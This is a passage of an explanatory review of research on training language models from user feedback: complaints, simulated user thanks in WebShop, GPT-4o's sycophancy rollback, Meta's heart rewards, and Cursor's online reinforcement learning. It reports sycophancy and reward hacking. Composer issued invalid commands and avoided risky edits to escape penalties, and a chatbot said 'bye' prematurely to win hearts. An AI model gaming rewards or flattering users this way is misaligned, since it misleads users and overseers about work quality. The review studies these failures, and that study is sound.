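Using the complaints raised both models' scores on MT-Bench but lowered them on WildBench. With conversations from LMSYS, a site where people compare chatbots, using the complaints raised only one model's score on MT-Bench and again lowered both models' scores on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess what users left unsaid may be less likely to closely follow detailed instructions, which are common in WildBench.

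Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback is a strong signal but biased evaluation hides it. They had a model plant errors in good answers to 500 difficult requests. For example, a command to delete inactive accounts from a database became a command to delete every account. The same model wrote feedback explaining how to fix each error. Two models then revised the faulty answers with and without this feedback. The researchers repeated the comparison with 1,000 real complaints from chat users.

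Finally, they gave a judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both revisions and asked which was better. The last column covers only the cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not.

| Errors and reviser | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the revision that fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.9% |
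| Real chats, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real chats, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Models changed the style more often when they revised without feedback, and the judge tended to favor such changes. Even telling a model only that something was wrong raised the share of planted errors it fixed, by 3 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 10 for Qwen3-8B.

The results for planted errors are good evidence that a true complaint helps and that a judge can miss the improvement. But these complaints were true by design, and a real user's may not be. In the real chats, "fixed" meant that the revision dealt with the complaint, which only one of the two revisers had seen. People also agreed less with the automatic check in the real chats, where agreement was 0.24 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

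One of Liu and colleagues' own results supports the reply. They used a reward model to compare new answers written with and without the complaint. Those written with the complaint scored higher 19% of the time when the model was given only the original request, and 48% of the time when it was also given the complaint. So hiding the complaint from the evaluator made the feedback look much worse, although 48% isn't an advantage.

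The reply doesn't settle whether training on complaints makes a model better at new requests, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model. A general bias against feedback can't explain the earlier results either, since GPT-4 scored both benchmarks with the same instructions and the scores rose on one of them. The bias may be worse on harder questions, though. As judge, Gemini 3 Flash chose the corrected answer 88% of the time for errors it could fix alone and 72% for those it could fix only with feedback. A stronger bias on harder questions could have lowered the WildBench scores in particular.

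The self-distillation results are better evidence on training. After training on chats rich in user feedback, Qwen3-8B gained 1.1 points on IFEval, which doesn't depend on a judge's taste. Models therefore seem to learn something from complaints that carries over to new requests, but the measured benefit so far is modest and depends on choosing the right conversations.

### Thanks for a failed attempt

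Many users are too polite to complain. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested how this politeness affects a model that learns from its own work. In most of the 127 runs, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters worked in WebShop, a simulated store where it had to find and buy what a user asked for. It attempted 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt in words. A judge then picked the attempts worth learning from, and the model trained on them overnight. The model started at about 13 out of 100 on a test.

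Kongsilp tried several judges, including a separate small model that read the user's reaction without seeing what the first model had done. He built three versions of this feedback reader. The first version did fairly well with users who reacted plainly, and he tested the other two with users who reacted more like real people.

| What chose the lessons | Test score after 14 days |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 60 to 63 in every run |
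| The model's own judgment | 27 on average, down from 55 on day 7 |
| Second feedback reader | 55 and 57 in two runs, 0 to 3 in the other three |
| Third feedback reader | 53 to 60 in four runs, 0 in the fifth |

The second reader scored polite goodbyes as approval. One user wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The user left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and the reader gave the attempt its top score. The thanks rewarded a failure, a little like attention rewarding a toddler for interrupting a telephone call. Each of the three runs that collapsed had learned from one to three failures scored this way on the first night. After that, the models mostly stopped buying anything.

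The third reader first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result, and the model learns nothing if there isn't one. On recorded reactions, this reader mistook 1.0% of goodbyes and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second. But it also recognized fewer plain acceptances (59% instead of 70%), which left the model with about two lessons a day. Kongsilp doesn't know why the four successful runs faded to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though few of their lessons were failures.

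A better reader doesn't help if the user is mistaken. In a second set of tests, the model worked in customer service, changing bookings and orders in a database that the customer couldn't see. Customers sincerely thanked it for jobs it hadn't done. The third reader understood them correctly, but the model had failed the task in 80% of the conversations that reader chose as lessons. A larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, went from completing 23% of the test tasks to 4%.

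Learning from true outcomes also lowered that model's score, to 13%, perhaps because most of its lessons came from airline tasks. With three runs for each judge, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference on the airline tasks was clearer, at 35% after learning from true outcomes and 2% after learning from customers' reactions.

Across 97 of the 14-day runs in the store, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores, with a rank correlation of ρ = −0.81 (−1 would be a perfect reverse ordering). Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed may produce only failures and so have nothing else to learn from. The first night is a fairer test because all the models started at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs with a feedback reader, the model learned from a failure that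 night, and six of those runs ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and the model in that run never learned from anything.

All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the ones in the store, so the study can't show how often real people thank a model after it fails. The models were also tiny by current standards, and a single lesson could make up most of a night's training. A larger model learning from thousands of people should be less fragile, but more data wouldn't remove the error if most people respond politely to the same failures.

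Many replies show no opinion of the answer they follow. *WildReward* (2026) instructs raters to score a user's satisfaction from 1 to 5 based on the user's next message. If that message is just "Okay, next question," the rater may judge the answer instead, and give a 4 if it was good or a 1 if it was poor. The score then reflects the rater's opinion rather than the user's.

### Thumbs and hearts

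On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that these ratings can favor agreeable answers, and that the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

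OpenAI calls this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the account doesn't show that the ratings alone would have caused the problem.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the model did well on the standard tests, none of which measured flattery, and users in a small live trial liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and released it. The company's live trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn such ratings would tend to do well in them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

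In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect at Meta. The reward was the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. Users give a heart to only about one answer in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million requests from the public.

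| Weight given to hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | n/a | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1.28 hearts per thousand answers instead of 1. The chatbot got the extra hearts by becoming more cheerful and saying goodbye too early. When one user typed gibberish, it said "bye" again and again. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one, so the reward model had learned to score farewells highly. Some of those hearts may have been thanks for the whole conversation, in which case the last message got credit that belonged to earlier ones, a problem Cobot's designers also had.

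The reward model also treated every answer without a heart reaction as a negative example, although nearly all answers receive none. It gave some proper refusals low scores and was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

### Training on what users do

Users also react through what they do with an answer. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses these reactions to train its models while people are working with them. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests the next change to a program and handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer presses a key to accept a suggestion or keeps typing. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept with probability p, the expected reward for making a suggestion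 is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. After training with a more complicated reward of this kind, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. A household helper could use the same calculation to decide when offering to clear a plate is worth the interruption.

Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a newly trained version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the model's changes stayed in users' programs 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

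Composer also learned to avoid penalties in two unintended ways. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky changes, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. A helper could avoid complaints in the same way by asking about every plate. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward.

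Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because they notice when work isn't done. That is more plausible for programmers, who can run the code, than for Meta's users or the airline customers. A customer who thanks an agent for canceling a flight can't see whether it was canceled, and a person who gives a heart to a warm answer about an illness may have no idea whether the answer is correct. All three groups may react sincerely, but only the programmers' reactions are likely to reflect the result.

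For some questions, the user's feelings are the best evidence available. The person who asked for a formal email is the best judge of whether it sounds formal enough, and a user's feeling of being patronized is evidence about how the model spoke to them. Feelings are less reliable when an answer is pleasant now but harmful later, as flattery can be. Waiting for later evidence can help in some of these cases. Kongsilp proposes learning from what people do afterwards, such as returning a purchase or canceling a booking. But later evidence can also be misleading. For example, people may keep faulty code in a program because they haven't noticed the fault.

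### Whose norm the model learns

Each chat user asks for what they want themselves, which may not suit other users. In one of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. This is a good reason to change that user's recipe but not everyone's. The researchers had a model classify real complaints by whether they should apply to all future users with the same question. It classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications.

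Training on unsorted complaints could make a minority's preference look like a general rule. Suppose one in ten people who ask for a pasta recipe complains that it isn't vegan, while the other nine cook what they were given. Every complaint then favors vegan recipes, so a method that learns little from other replies would move the model toward what one person in ten wants.

Users also react more during some activities than others. Heart reactions to Meta's chatbot clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bonded with it. Training on hearts increased their number most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. Users who wanted a quick fact also got the more affectionate chatbot.

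Training a separate model for each user avoids this. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who liked short, casual answers for beginners. After 50 replies from this user, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 replies, more than 95%. When another simulated user reversed their preferences halfway through, the model soon adapted. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted a model to simulated users from different professions in about ten sessions each. Their system extracts a score from each reaction, and also a hint if the user has said what to do differently. For example, it extracts both from "You should have checked the file first", but only a score from "thanks, looks good".

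A model that adapts this well to one person has learned that person's preferences, which may not match a norm. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, their method maximizes the hidden reward of whoever is replying. If that person wants help deceiving somebody, nothing in the method identifies the request as wrong, and the person to be deceived isn't in the conversation to object, as a dinner guest can when a plate is taken too early. The researchers warn that users could steer a model toward unsafe behavior over time. Liu and colleagues found users praising models for answering requests the models should have refused. They leave open whose preferences a model should follow.

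Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. Programmers in one company share coding conventions, so corrections from several of them could teach a model a group norm. To tell that norm from one programmer's habit, the model would need to track who objected to what.
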